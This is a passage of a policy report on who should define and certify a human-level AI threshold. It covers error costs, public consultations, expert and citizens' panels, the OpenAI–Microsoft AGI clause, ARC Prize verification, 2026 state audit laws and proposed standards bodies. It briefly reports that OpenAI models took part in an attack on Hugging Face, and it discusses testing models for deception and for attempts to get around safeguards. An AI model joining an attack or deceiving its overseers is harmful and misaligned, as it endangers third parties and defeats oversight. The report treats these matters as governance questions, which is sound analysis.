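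Any confidence requirement favours some parties over others. The specimen clause requires 97.5% confidence for each condition. If one loosely treats that as a 0.975 probability that the system qualifies, the rule suits a party that loses 39 times as much from a false declaration as from a missed one. Few safety regulators would say their losses fit that ratio. Aguilera Briones notes that it is reasonable to tolerate false positives in a definition meant to trigger protective action early, but not in one meant to settle public claims that human-level AI has arrived.

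The formula also assumes that everybody wants a correct verdict. If the union's members would lose their jobs to a system that qualifies, a missed declaration helps them and *M* is negative. No probability would then make them want a declaration, and no improvement in the test would satisfy them. In Messick's terms, their objection is about policy, so a committee could not answer it with more data on accuracy.

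### Public comment

Standards bodies and governments usually consult affected parties by publishing a draft and inviting comments. The United Kingdom has done this for a human-level criterion that covers driving, not general intelligence.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked how safe a self-driving vehicle should be. They offered three standards:

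- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

Fewer than 90 respondents answered. The most popular of the three standards was "safer than the average human driver", with 24 responses (27%), but 38 respondents (43%) chose "none of the above". The commissions also proposed that a government minister, advised by a specialist regulator, should decide whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself, and 59 of 82 responses (72%) agreed. Respondents therefore agreed much more on who should decide than on the criterion. The commissions concluded that there was no single right answer, because choosing a standard involves political judgement while applying it takes technical expertise.

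The government chose the competent and careful driver as its threshold, then held a second public consultation. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024), the consultation ran for eight weeks in 2022. Officials analysed 69 responses, 38 from organisations and 31 from individuals. They judged 56% of the responses with a clear enough view to be in favour, 39% against and 5% neutral. Among organisations, 73% were in favour, which implies that only about a third of individuals were.

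Some opponents wanted a stricter standard, and others thought this one was less strict than the government intended. None thought it was too strict. The government considers a competent and careful driver safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. It kept the standard and wrote it into the Automated Vehicles Bill, arguing that a stricter one could delay a technology that would prevent deaths.

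This consultation is weak evidence of what the British public accepts, because the respondents volunteered and included ten research, consultancy and professional organisations, seven legal ones and one disability group. A few dozen more responses could have reversed the result. The consultation was more useful for finding faults in the draft. Many respondents asked what "competent and careful" would mean for a machine, and the Department for Transport promised a statement of safety principles to explain it.

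Comments also have more influence when officials have to answer them in public. The criteria for public participation in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include a consultation on AI policy or law since 2024 and either an official summary of the comments or an explanation of how officials handled them. Companies that set their own thresholds may not consult the public at all. For one provider, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence of public consultation on acceptable levels of risk.

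A standards committee could improve ordinary public comment with little extra work by publishing its own estimates of *F* and *M* for each affected group alongside the draft. A translator might not know whether the 15th percentile is a sensible minimum, but she could still tell the committee if it had badly underestimated how much a false declaration would harm her.

### Surveys and Delphi panels

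Survey organisers choose whom to ask, so they can reach people who would never write to a government department, but they still depend on who replies. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the researcher emailed 1,090 people who worked in or studied AI, and 10% responded. At that response rate, even a clear majority proves little about the whole group. If 60% of those who replied had supported some threshold, the share among everyone he contacted could have been anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply.

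That survey also set its definition of AGI in advance, as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This made the answers comparable, which was reasonable in a survey about risk, but the answers cannot show which definition the respondents would accept. To validate a threshold, it would be better to describe its consequences and ask people how bad each would be for them, which they can answer without having an opinion about AGI.

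A Delphi panel answers the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, members see each other's ratings and reasons without names, and can change their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds in late 2025. They chose the method partly because anonymity reduces the pressure to conform or to defer to high-status people.

The Millennium Project's *AGI Governance Phase 2 draft* (2024) used a version of the Delphi method without rounds, in which participants could return and edit their answers until the deadline. Between 15 November and 31 December 2023, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. The study recruited politicians, lawyers, diplomats and ethicists as well as AGI experts, but it asked them how to govern AGI rather than how to define it.

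Delphi panels usually look for agreement, but a variant called a Policy Delphi also tries to expose disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports one with 29 European experts in mid-2024. The first round aimed to identify the issues that divided them most, including the role of citizens in governing AI. Few of the experts came from industry, whereas many standards committees are weighted towards it.

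This variant suits a disputed threshold better than a search for consensus does, because a committee most needs to know how large the disagreement is and what causes it. Experts can also help estimate losses for which no data exist, but they cannot consent on anyone else's behalf. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged that the public was the most vulnerable group, but the public had not been asked. Similarly, a professor of AI law who predicts how many translators will lose work does not speak for those translators.

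### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel gives members of the public, often chosen by lottery, time to hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. It avoids some weaknesses of the other methods because members do not need a lobby group to get a seat and can learn enough to discuss a technical question.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes questions for judging such a process, including whether the public knows about it and is willing and able to take part. In its worked example, a British assembly on the risks of persuasive AI finds enough willing members, but the wider public has only a limited understanding of how the assembly's recommendations would influence policy. In such a case, people outside the assembly may not accept the result even if its members had a fair say.

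Small groups can also drop out by chance. If a group makes up 2% of the population, each randomly chosen member has a 98% chance of not belonging to it. The chance that a panel of 100 includes nobody from the group is

0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. With ten separate groups of that size, there is a 77% chance that at least one of them has nobody on the panel. To reduce the risk for a single group to 1%, the organisers would need about 228 members, which is a lot of people for a real discussion.

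They could reserve seats for small groups instead, but they would have to know in advance which groups matter, and one or two people may represent a varied group badly. A small panel works better if it invites witnesses from many groups and then judges the evidence, as a jury does.

A citizens' panel could discuss how bad each kind of certification mistake would be and whose losses should count most. Asking the panel whether a system is AGI would make little sense, because that depends on test results. Testers would estimate the probability that the system qualifies, and the panel's judgement would determine how high that probability has to be. The two law commissions recommended the same division between political and technical questions for self-driving vehicles.

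### Definitions written in other countries

Whole countries can be affected by a threshold they had no say in. Aguilera Briones proposes the term "definitional sovereignty" for a country's ability to set, contest and certify the criterion for when a disputed technology counts as achieved, through institutions that answer to its own public. He divides it into the power to write the criterion, to certify that a system meets it, and to revise it with a public justification.

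Few countries have all of these, but he describes several positions between writing a definition and simply receiving one. A definition-maker writes the criterion, certifies against it and revises it. The leading AI developers come close to this for their own definitions. A co-author helps write criteria in standards bodies and benchmark groups. A "contesting taker" adopts a foreign criterion but has the experts to dispute it, show where it fails local interests and refuse particular revisions. An ordinary definition-taker adopts the criterion in full and accepts each revision.

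Aguilera Briones puts Latin America mostly in the last position. The 19 countries in a regional AI index receive about 1.12% of the world's AI investment, although they produce about 6.6% of world output. These figures show that the region's AI industry is small, but they are weaker evidence about its influence on definitions, because a country with little investment can still vote in ISO if it takes part. His argument about how dependence starts is more convincing. A government that measures its progress with an imported index of AI "maturity" will tend to spend public money on closing whatever gaps its designers chose to measure.

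Private contracts add to the imbalance. OpenAI and Microsoft have twice renegotiated what a declaration of AGI would mean for their partnership. A state that had relied on their definition would have had no say in either change.

A country that writes its own definition can still let one interest control it. If a ministry let the country's largest AI company draft the criterion, a domestic interest would replace a foreign one. Aguilera Briones's concept of definitional sovereignty therefore also requires the domestic process to represent several interests, give its reasons and be open to review by courts or other authorities.

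The main objection is that shared definitions are a public good. With one threshold, a test result or audit from one country is useful in another, governments can compare results, and small states avoid the cost of writing and maintaining their own standards. If every country had its own definition of AGI, a developer would face dozens of tests and might enter the smallest markets last.

Aguilera Briones replies that he accepts common standards and opposes only their unaccountable adoption. A state can use the international definition as long as the state can examine it, contest it and decline a revision. This answers most of the objection, but if ten states each declined a different revision, they would soon be using ten editions, and results under one edition would no longer count under another.

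Separating the test method from the pass mark would reduce this conflict. The Scottish Law Commission reports that, in the British consultation on self-driving vehicles, the engineering company HORIBA MIRA suggested that countries agree on testing standards internationally and that each decide which results are acceptable for its own population. For AGI, laboratories everywhere could run the same tests and report the same scores, while one state required the 15th percentile in every domain and a more cautious one required the 30th. To compare systems with its own adults, each state would still need results from a sample of them, which would be expensive for a small country.

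A state that chose only the pass mark would be accepting others' choice of domains and tasks. It would need a few specialists to check whether the test left out something that mattered locally, such as ability in a language no developer had trained for. Aguilera Briones says this analytic capacity costs less than computing power. That is plausible, but he gives no estimate, and he discloses that he would benefit professionally if governments took up his research programme.

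## Who declares the threshold met

Once a committee or a country has fixed a threshold, someone has to apply it to a system and announce the result. Any competent tester would reach the same verdict in clear cases, but when a case is close or evidence is missing, the verdict depends partly on who gives it and who can challenge it. There are five plausible arrangements.

| Who declares | Who writes the criterion | Who pays | Who tests | Who hears appeals | Who can revise the criterion |
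|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | Nobody | The developer |
| A panel named in a contract | The parties | Usually the parties | The panel, or a laboratory it hires | A court or arbitrator, if the contract allows | The parties, by amending the contract |
| A benchmark organisation | The organisation | Donors, who may include developers | The organisation | Usually nobody outside it | The organisation |
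| An accredited certifier | A standards committee, regulator or scheme owner | Usually the developer | An accredited laboratory | The certifier, then the accreditation body | Whoever wrote it |
| A public or international body | Legislators, an agency or member states | Taxpayers, or industry through fees | The body, or laboratories it appoints | Courts, at least within a country | Whoever wrote it |

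A real scheme could combine these typical forms. For example, a law might let an accredited certifier use a benchmark organisation's test. Accredited certification most clearly separates writing the criterion from applying it, because the certifier usually applies one that someone else wrote. A developer or a benchmark organisation does both and could change the criterion after seeing a result.

Appeals mostly protect developers. A translator who loses work after a declaration is neither a party to the contract nor the certifier's customer, so she usually has nobody to appeal to. She would have the best chance if a public body made the declaration, because courts in many countries can review official decisions.

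### Declarations by developers

A developer knows its own systems better than anyone else and can test them before release, so it can announce a result quickly and at little expense. But readers have to trust the company's choice of tests and its figures. TNW reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after it launched GPT-6 Astra. Customers who had relied on the original figures had no part in checking either set.

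A law could still use a developer's declaration. If a company announced that it had built AGI, a regulator could apply the duties for AGI without further tests, and the company would find it awkward to argue that its own claim was false. However, companies could avoid such a law by calling their systems something else.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

Only one contract with a test for AGI is publicly known. The companies that signed it have published summaries of its terms but not the contract itself, and some of the best-known details come from press reports.

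In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The 2019 announcement contained no test for whether AGI had been achieved, and OpenAI's Charter defined AGI but gave no way to measure it.

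The $100 billion criterion comes from a December 2024 report in The Information, which cited documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. Under the reported agreement, which OpenAI and Microsoft made in 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. If the reported wording is accurate, the systems only had to be able to earn this much, so a declaration could have rested on a profit forecast. The other company could easily dispute a forecast, whereas an auditor could confirm profits already earned.

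Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI might decide too early. The two press accounts are compatible, since a contract can set a criterion and let one party say when it is met.

On 28 October 2025, the companies announced a new agreement. According to OpenAI's (2025) summary, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced amended terms.

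| What Microsoft received | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and exclusive hosting of its API (the interface that other software uses to reach the models) | Until AGI | Licence no longer exclusive; OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap |
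| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |

Under the October terms, if the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, Microsoft would have lost its access to the research methods three years early. Yet OpenAI's summary did not specify who would sit on the panel, who would appoint and pay its members, what definition they would apply, or whether either company could challenge their decision. TechRadar pointed out at the time that the announcement devoted a single sentence to the panel.

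According to the summary, the panel also had no role until OpenAI made a declaration, so it could have corrected a false declaration but not a failure to declare. This may be good enough for a contract in which the declaring party gains from the declaration. It would work badly in a safety law, because a developer could delay its duties by not making a declaration.

A joint statement in February 2026 said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. The public never learned what that definition was or whether it still included the $100 billion figure.

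Willison reads the April terms as the end of the AGI clause, and notes that The Verge does too. That is reasonable for the payments and exclusive rights, which no longer depend on AGI. It is less certain for the rest of the contract, because Microsoft's announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. As of late 2026, there is no public sign that the panel ever considered a case.

When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, his remark had no effect on the revenue payments. A year earlier, the companies might have had to settle whether an executive's personal belief counted as a declaration by OpenAI. A contract that depends on a declaration should therefore state who must sign the declaration and what form it must take.

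The April terms also avoid the need for a panel by setting a date and capping payments. This provides the simplicity and predictability that Microsoft gave as aims of the amendment. Other firms could do the same if their contracts use AGI only to mark when a payment or licence should end. They would still need a test if one party had paid for a particular ability, such as running a warehouse unaided.

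### ARC Prize's verified scores

Of existing benchmark organisations, ARC Prize comes closest to one that could give a verdict. Its testing policy resembles a certifier's rules in several ways. ARC Prize tests leading models on unpublished tasks and requires the models' providers to agree not to keep the data. Donors, who include AI developers, get no access to the secret tasks and cannot delay a result. Board members and staff must disclose any interest in a developer, such as shares or a job offer, and take no part in decisions about testing it or publishing its results. Three outside academics review the methods, but not each result.

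Only the makers of verified submissions may display ARC Prize's badge, and only beside the verified score. If the organisation has reason to believe that a party has manipulated a result, it can remove the result, announce the removal and bar that party from future tests.

In other ways the policy falls short of what a certificate would need:

- **Access.** ARC Prize chooses which models to test. A commercial model normally qualifies only if its API earns more than $10 million a month, so a small firm or a university can't insist on a test.
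- **Precision.** Each score comes from a single run, which is weak evidence for a system close to a pass mark.
- **Appeals.** The policy describes how ARC Prize would investigate a suspected violation, but not how a developer could contest the outcome.
- **Cost.** The policy caps a run at $10,000, but each of the Astra runs that ARC Prize reported on its hidden games cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

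The last difference may have a good explanation, since ARC Prize reserves the right to change its selection criteria at any time. A certifier would have to record such an exception, because any developer that had failed under the cap could fairly ask for the same allowance.

The policy also helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games than on the public ones, when ARC Prize expects the opposite because the public games are harder. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, familiarity with the public games explains it better than difficulty does.

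ARC Prize verifies scores but does not declare AGI, and it made no exception for Astra. This is because it uses its tests to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. A high score shows only that the test no longer detects a gap. The organisation then looks for something that AI still does badly and builds the next test around it, releasing a new version roughly once a year.

This is a sensible way to direct research but an awkward basis for a legal threshold. If a law defined AGI as a system with no gap on the latest ARC-AGI test, the threshold would move every year, and each new test could delay a finding that AGI had been reached. It would be better for a benchmark organisation to act as the laboratory and report results, and for a certifier to compare them with a criterion that stays fixed for a stated period.

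### Can a certifier be independent of the developer?

Companies usually pay the certifiers that examine their products, so a certifier that often refuses certificates may lose customers to one that rarely does. Accreditation makes careless certification less likely, because the accreditation body can withdraw its recognition from a careless certifier.

Competition between certifiers also lets a developer get around a limit on retests. If an unqualified system had a 2.5% chance of passing each test by luck, a developer that quietly tried five certifiers would have about a 12% chance of getting a certificate. A scheme owner could prevent this by requiring developers to register each application publicly before the test and by counting attempts across all certifiers.

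Certifiers of AI may depend on developers for more than fees. After OpenAI's models took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR investigated. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, the inquiry used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An investigator that needs free credits could not easily do such work again if the company refused to provide them, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased. A law could require developers to give any accredited certifier access and computing power, or require all developers to contribute to a fund that pays for both.

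### The 2026 audit laws

Two American states passed laws in 2026 that create work for independent assessors of AI. Neither law requires them to decide whether a system is AGI.

SB 813, one of two bills California's governor signed on 9 September, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set rules for "independent verification organisations", which will assess the risks of AI systems and models. The agency must begin certifying these organisations by 1 January 2028. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. Because the state will certify the assessors and not the AI, this step is closer to what standards call accreditation.

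An earlier version of SB 813 gave standards a larger role. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, it would have set up a state commission to write two levels of criteria, the lower for compliance with California law and the higher for systems that went well beyond it. That commission could have been well suited to write a human-level threshold, although the analysis mentions only legal compliance and safety.

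The second bill, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, it includes standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) summarises a March 2026 version that also banned conflicts of interest and let people report misconduct by auditors. The final text may differ.

Illinois went further and made audits compulsory for the largest developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July, the first state law of this kind. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), it applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and that develop frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent third party every year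 to audit their compliance. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Akerman explained that auditors would check whether developers follow their own published safety protocols. This is the auditor's main task, so a developer with modest protocols could pass more easily than one with ambitious protocols. An auditor might never have to compare a model's abilities with people's.

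On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these reported terms would determine whether a system is superintelligent, or even human-level.

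The state laws could still help someone who wanted to certify AGI, because they will produce registered auditors experienced in examining AI developers. A later law could give these auditors a human-level threshold to apply. They would first have to hire people who can run capability tests, since checking a company's compliance with its own protocols takes different skills.

### Hassabis's proposed standards body

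Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a new American body to test the most capable models before companies release them. He took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, proposed these main features:

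- The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.
- Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power.
- The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that reached certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class".
- Developers would at first share Frontier-class models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, a model would have to pass it before deployment in the United States.
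- The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other serious risks, along with signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
- The body would update its tests, perhaps every three months, and replace any that had become too easy.

"Frontier-class" is a different kind of threshold from "human-level". The body Hassabis proposes would use benchmarks to decide which models need a safety assessment. It would not determine whether a model has all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, which is how he describes AGI. Because the body would keep updating the benchmarks to match what AI can do, an unchanged model could be Frontier-class in January and fall below the threshold in July. A human-level threshold changes only if the committee or the people in the baseline change.

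The proposal quickly gained support. According to Fortune (2026), its backers included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, all current or former policy specialists, note that Bloomberg reported within three days that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same model. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body working before the end of the year.

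The main disagreement is over who should make the final decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), it could block the release of models from the agency's first day. Hassabis's gradual approach has the advantage that developers would not have to comply with a test before it had been shown to work. But a developer that expected to fail could opt out of the voluntary phase, and its model might be the one that most needed testing.

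Industry funding raises the same concern as fees paid to a certifier. Developers would also help design the first tests. As safeguards, Hassabis proposes federal oversight, independent experts on the board and, eventually, secret tests that the body writes without the developers. The effectiveness of these safeguards depends on details he leaves open, such as how many seats the experts would have and who would appoint them. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, because no company could threaten to stop paying after an unwelcome result.

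The benchmark thresholds could also give developers a reason to score badly. Once Frontier-class models had to pass an assessment, a company could avoid the delay by keeping its model's scores just below the threshold. Hassabis expects the label to carry prestige, which may be enough to make companies seek it while the scheme is voluntary, but a company racing a competitor to market might prefer to release a month earlier. The body could reduce the problem by running the benchmarks itself and classifying models as Frontier-class on other evidence, such as the computing power used to train them.

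The proposal also has no appeals process, which the body would need before it could keep a product off the market. Anyone who used the same structure to certify AGI would need one too.

### Certification by the United Nations

The UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA), an association of the assembly's former presidents, commissioned a report on AGI from nine experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Jerome Glenn, head of The Millennium Project, chaired the panel. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the report's publication on 28 May 2025.

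The panel asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures: an observatory to track progress, a certification system, an international convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI. The certification system is titled "International System of Best Practices and Certification for Secure and Trustworthy AGI". Under that title, dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025) quotes only one sentence, about the need for strong governance. The Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), has the same sentence. The sentence doesn't specify who would issue certificates, pay for tests or hear appeals.

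The chair, Glenn, is more specific in his slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*. He writes that the system would certify the security, development and use of AGI. This would include verifying that an AGI is aligned with human values, stays under control and does not deceive people.

The proposed certificate would address whether an AGI is safe to trust, but it would not establish that a system is AGI. Someone would have to decide that first to know which systems need a certificate. The panel's report defines AGI in more than one way. Its introduction describes AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks. The mandate in its annex describes a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously to solve many new problems. A system that matched people at most cognitive tasks but could not change its own code would be AGI under the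 introduction and probably not under the mandate.

In an earlier survey, The Millennium Project asked experts how a UN agency should certify national licensing of non-military AGI systems. The question suggests a division of work in which each country would license the systems and the UN agency would check that it did so properly. The agency's role would resemble that of the bodies that now oversee national accreditation, and it would not have to test every model itself. Countries without laboratories might rely on licences from other countries, but this would help them only if they could also question those licences.

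The UNCPGA can recommend a certification system but cannot create one. The panel submitted its report to the President of the General Assembly, and as of late 2026 there is no public sign that the assembly has set up such a system. A UN body could probably claim to represent more of the people affected than a company or one country's agency could. It would probably also be the slowest of the three to act, and its member states would have to agree on whose values to test for.

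### What a certificate covers

Whoever issues the certificate has to state exactly what it applies to. The specimen clause lists the model version, harness, tools and memory settings. ARC Prize's configuration file for each test also records the reasoning level and token limits (the maximum amount of text the model may process). A certificate would need to list all of these, plus the safeguards.

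Safeguards can change whether a model meets the threshold. If a company blocks its model from answering questions about dangerous chemicals, the model will refuse some legitimate chemistry tasks and get no marks for them. A certificate for buyers should be based on tests with the safeguards on, because buyers care about the product on sale. A law meant to control dangerous abilities should rely on tests with them off, since someone who stole the model could remove them. The same model could correctly be judged below the threshold with safeguards on and above it with them off.

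A certificate also needs rules for when it ends. ARC Prize's policy has no expiry date for scores, although the organisation may remove old models from its list. The Illinois law has something closer to a renewal rule. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must publish a new transparency report before they deploy a "substantially modified" frontier model. A certifier would have to make that phrase more precise. One possible set of rules is:

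| What changes | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | It ends, and the developer must apply again |
| The harness, tools, memory or computing limit change | It ends, unless the laboratory tested the new setting |
| A safeguard becomes stricter or looser | It continues only if a shorter test confirms the result |
| The price or the design of the app changes | It continues |
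| Evidence emerges that the model saw the secret tasks or cheated | The certifier suspends it and investigates |
| The committee publishes a new edition of the standard | It continues under the old edition until it expires |

These rules work badly for a system that learns from its users. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues requires long-term memory, so a system that meets it will change whenever it stores something new. If any change ended the certificate, the system could lose it on the first day of use. The certificate would have to cover the starting version and the way the system learns. The certifier could then test copies after several weeks of use to see whether they still met the threshold.

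Regular checks would also catch changes that a developer didn't report, since a company can alter a model on its own servers without customers noticing. Suppose a certified system succeeds at 97% of routine tasks, and the certifier gives it 100 new ones every month and treats eight or more failures as a warning. If an update lowered the success rate to 90%, the first check after the update would have about a 79% chance of catching the drop. An unchanged system would have about a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm each month, and about a 12% chance of doing so at least once in a year. A warning should therefore lead to a full retest before the certifier withdraws the certification.

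The duties that come with a certificate should not always end when the certificate does. If a safety law applied only to certified AGI, a developer could escape it by retraining the model slightly and not applying again. To prevent this, the developer could lose the right to advertise the certificate after the update but keep the legal duties until a new test showed that the system no longer met the threshold. A law could also let the regulator order that test at the developer's expense.

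## Whether one certified threshold is worth having

Writing a human-level standard would take years, and testing systems against it would be expensive. Supporters therefore have to show that somebody needs one. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some legal and contractual consequences depend on a yes-or-no verdict about whether a system is AGI.
2. A fair verdict requires a criterion that someone fixed in advance.
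3. A standards process is the most accountable way to fix that criterion.
4. Standards bodies should therefore set a human-level threshold that certifiers can apply.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion might not follow, because a threshold could meet a real need and still do more harm than good. Developers might game it, or a committee might set it before anyone knows how to measure general ability.

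### Whether any consequences need a verdict

Aguilera Briones argues that regulation, contractual rights and investment can all depend on public verdicts that AGI has arrived, so the definition behind those verdicts has to give a yes or no answer. He accepts that other purposes need other kinds of definition. For example, people who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate vagueness, and forecasters do better with a definition tied to a measurable trend.

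The main objection to a certified threshold is that these consequences could depend on something else. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI trigger for their revenue payments with a date and a cap. Lawmakers mostly don't use such a trigger either. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied rules in places, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Three-quarters of the binding instruments they found do not define general-purpose AI.

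However, the same study found that the prohibitions in such laws cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so they can generally be enforced only after harm occurs. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions studied requires developers to evaluate their models. A law that places duties on developers before any harm occurs needs a rule for which models it covers.

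That rule has to give a yes or a no, but it could be based on computing power, revenue or a dangerous ability. The first premise therefore holds only where a contract, a law or a public claim refers to AGI itself. Aguilera Briones limits his argument similarly, accepting that research on controlling AI systems and on catastrophic capabilities can proceed without deciding whether any system is AGI.

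### Whether the criterion has to come first

Courts often manage without a precise criterion. A judge can decide after an accident whether a driver took reasonable care, and could hear experts and decide whether a system was "generally as capable as a person". This might work for a rare dispute between two large companies, but it would work badly for a developer that needs to know before release whether a law applies to its model. Judges also have no earlier cases of AGI to compare a system with, while they have many earlier cases about drivers.

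A more serious problem is that each side could choose its tests after seeing the results. To expose this kind of weakness, Aguilera Briones scores definitions of AGI on five questions:

- **Testability.** Could competent testers apply the definition and agree on the result?
- **Breadth.** Does it require ability across domains listed in advance, or on tasks for which nobody prepared the system?
- **Autonomy.** Does it state whether the system must act on its own or whether answering prompts is enough?
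- **Comparison.** Does it specify the comparison group, or some other standard, precisely enough to test?
- **Stability.** Does the rule keep its meaning over time, with numbered versions and no changes after the results are known?

He gives each definition a low, partial or high score on each question. He doesn't add the scores up, because a total would hide the disagreements he wants to show.

| What the definition counts | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
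|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of performance and generality | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Profile of cognitive abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
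| No fixed unit | Low | – | – | – | – |

No definition in the table scores high on stability. The learning-efficiency definition loses marks there because ARC-AGI-2 was so much harder than the first version that scores on the two are not comparable. These stability scores are the table's best evidence for a standards process, since standards bodies already publish numbered editions and consult on changes.

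The specimen clause in this report would get only a partial score on autonomy, because it implies that answering prompts is enough but never says so. This is also easy to fix by adding a sentence that states it.

Aguilera Briones separately audits each definition's governance, recording who wrote the definition, who gains from its verdicts, who certifies systems, who can check or overturn a result, and who can revise the rule. He doesn't score the answers, because an author's interest in a definition doesn't make it false. The audit shows that a well-written definition can have weak governance. For example, he found no documented financial interest in the verdicts of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but its authors grade the systems themselves and nobody hears appeals.

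The scores are weak evidence. One person chose the definitions, wrote the questions and did all the scoring, and nobody has tested whether other raters would agree with him. They might disagree about the cognitive profile, which he scores high on testability because it draws on established psychological tests. Hendrycks and colleagues supply no fixed questions and expect different graders to make their own estimates, so a second rater could reasonably call its testability partial. That would leave learning efficiency with the best scores. He also assembled the lowest-scoring full definition, the one that counts tasks, from common phrases. Nobody had proposed it in that form, so its low scores may be poor evidence about any particular definition.

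His evidence about AI systems comes from 2024 and 2025, and later results have made some of it outdated, most clearly on ARC-AGI-2. This affects his verdicts on whether AGI had arrived more than it affects the table, where he mostly judges how the definitions were written. The table supports setting a criterion before testing a system, but it doesn't show that a standards body should be the one to set it.

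### Whether standards bodies are the most accountable authors

Members of standards committees do not answer to voters. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) said that standardisation was arguably where "the real rule-making" under the act would happen, and noted that industrial lobbying is common in standards bodies. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how the EU can connect standards with fundamental rights, which belong to a very different conceptual sphere. Industry holds a large share of the seats on several national AI committees, which makes both concerns more pressing.

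One reply is that standards committees have considerable discretion but must stay within legal norms (*It's complicated*, 2025). If the AI Act required companies to test a system's input data for discrimination but not its output, for instance, a committee could not necessarily demand output tests as well. This limit offers some reassurance about standards that support the AI Act, but much less about an AGI standard, because the committee would have no comparable law to stay within unless a legislature first decided what the threshold was for.

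A standards process is still more open than the most likely alternatives. Developers can change their own definitions without asking anyone, and the parties to a private contract can keep theirs secret, whereas a standards body usually has to circulate drafts, consider objections and hold votes. A legislature is more accountable than any of these, but its members are not well suited to choosing tasks or designing a human sample. The third premise is therefore convincing for the test method but doubtful for the pass mark, because setting the pass mark means deciding whose losses matter most.

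### Value judgements in "general intelligence"

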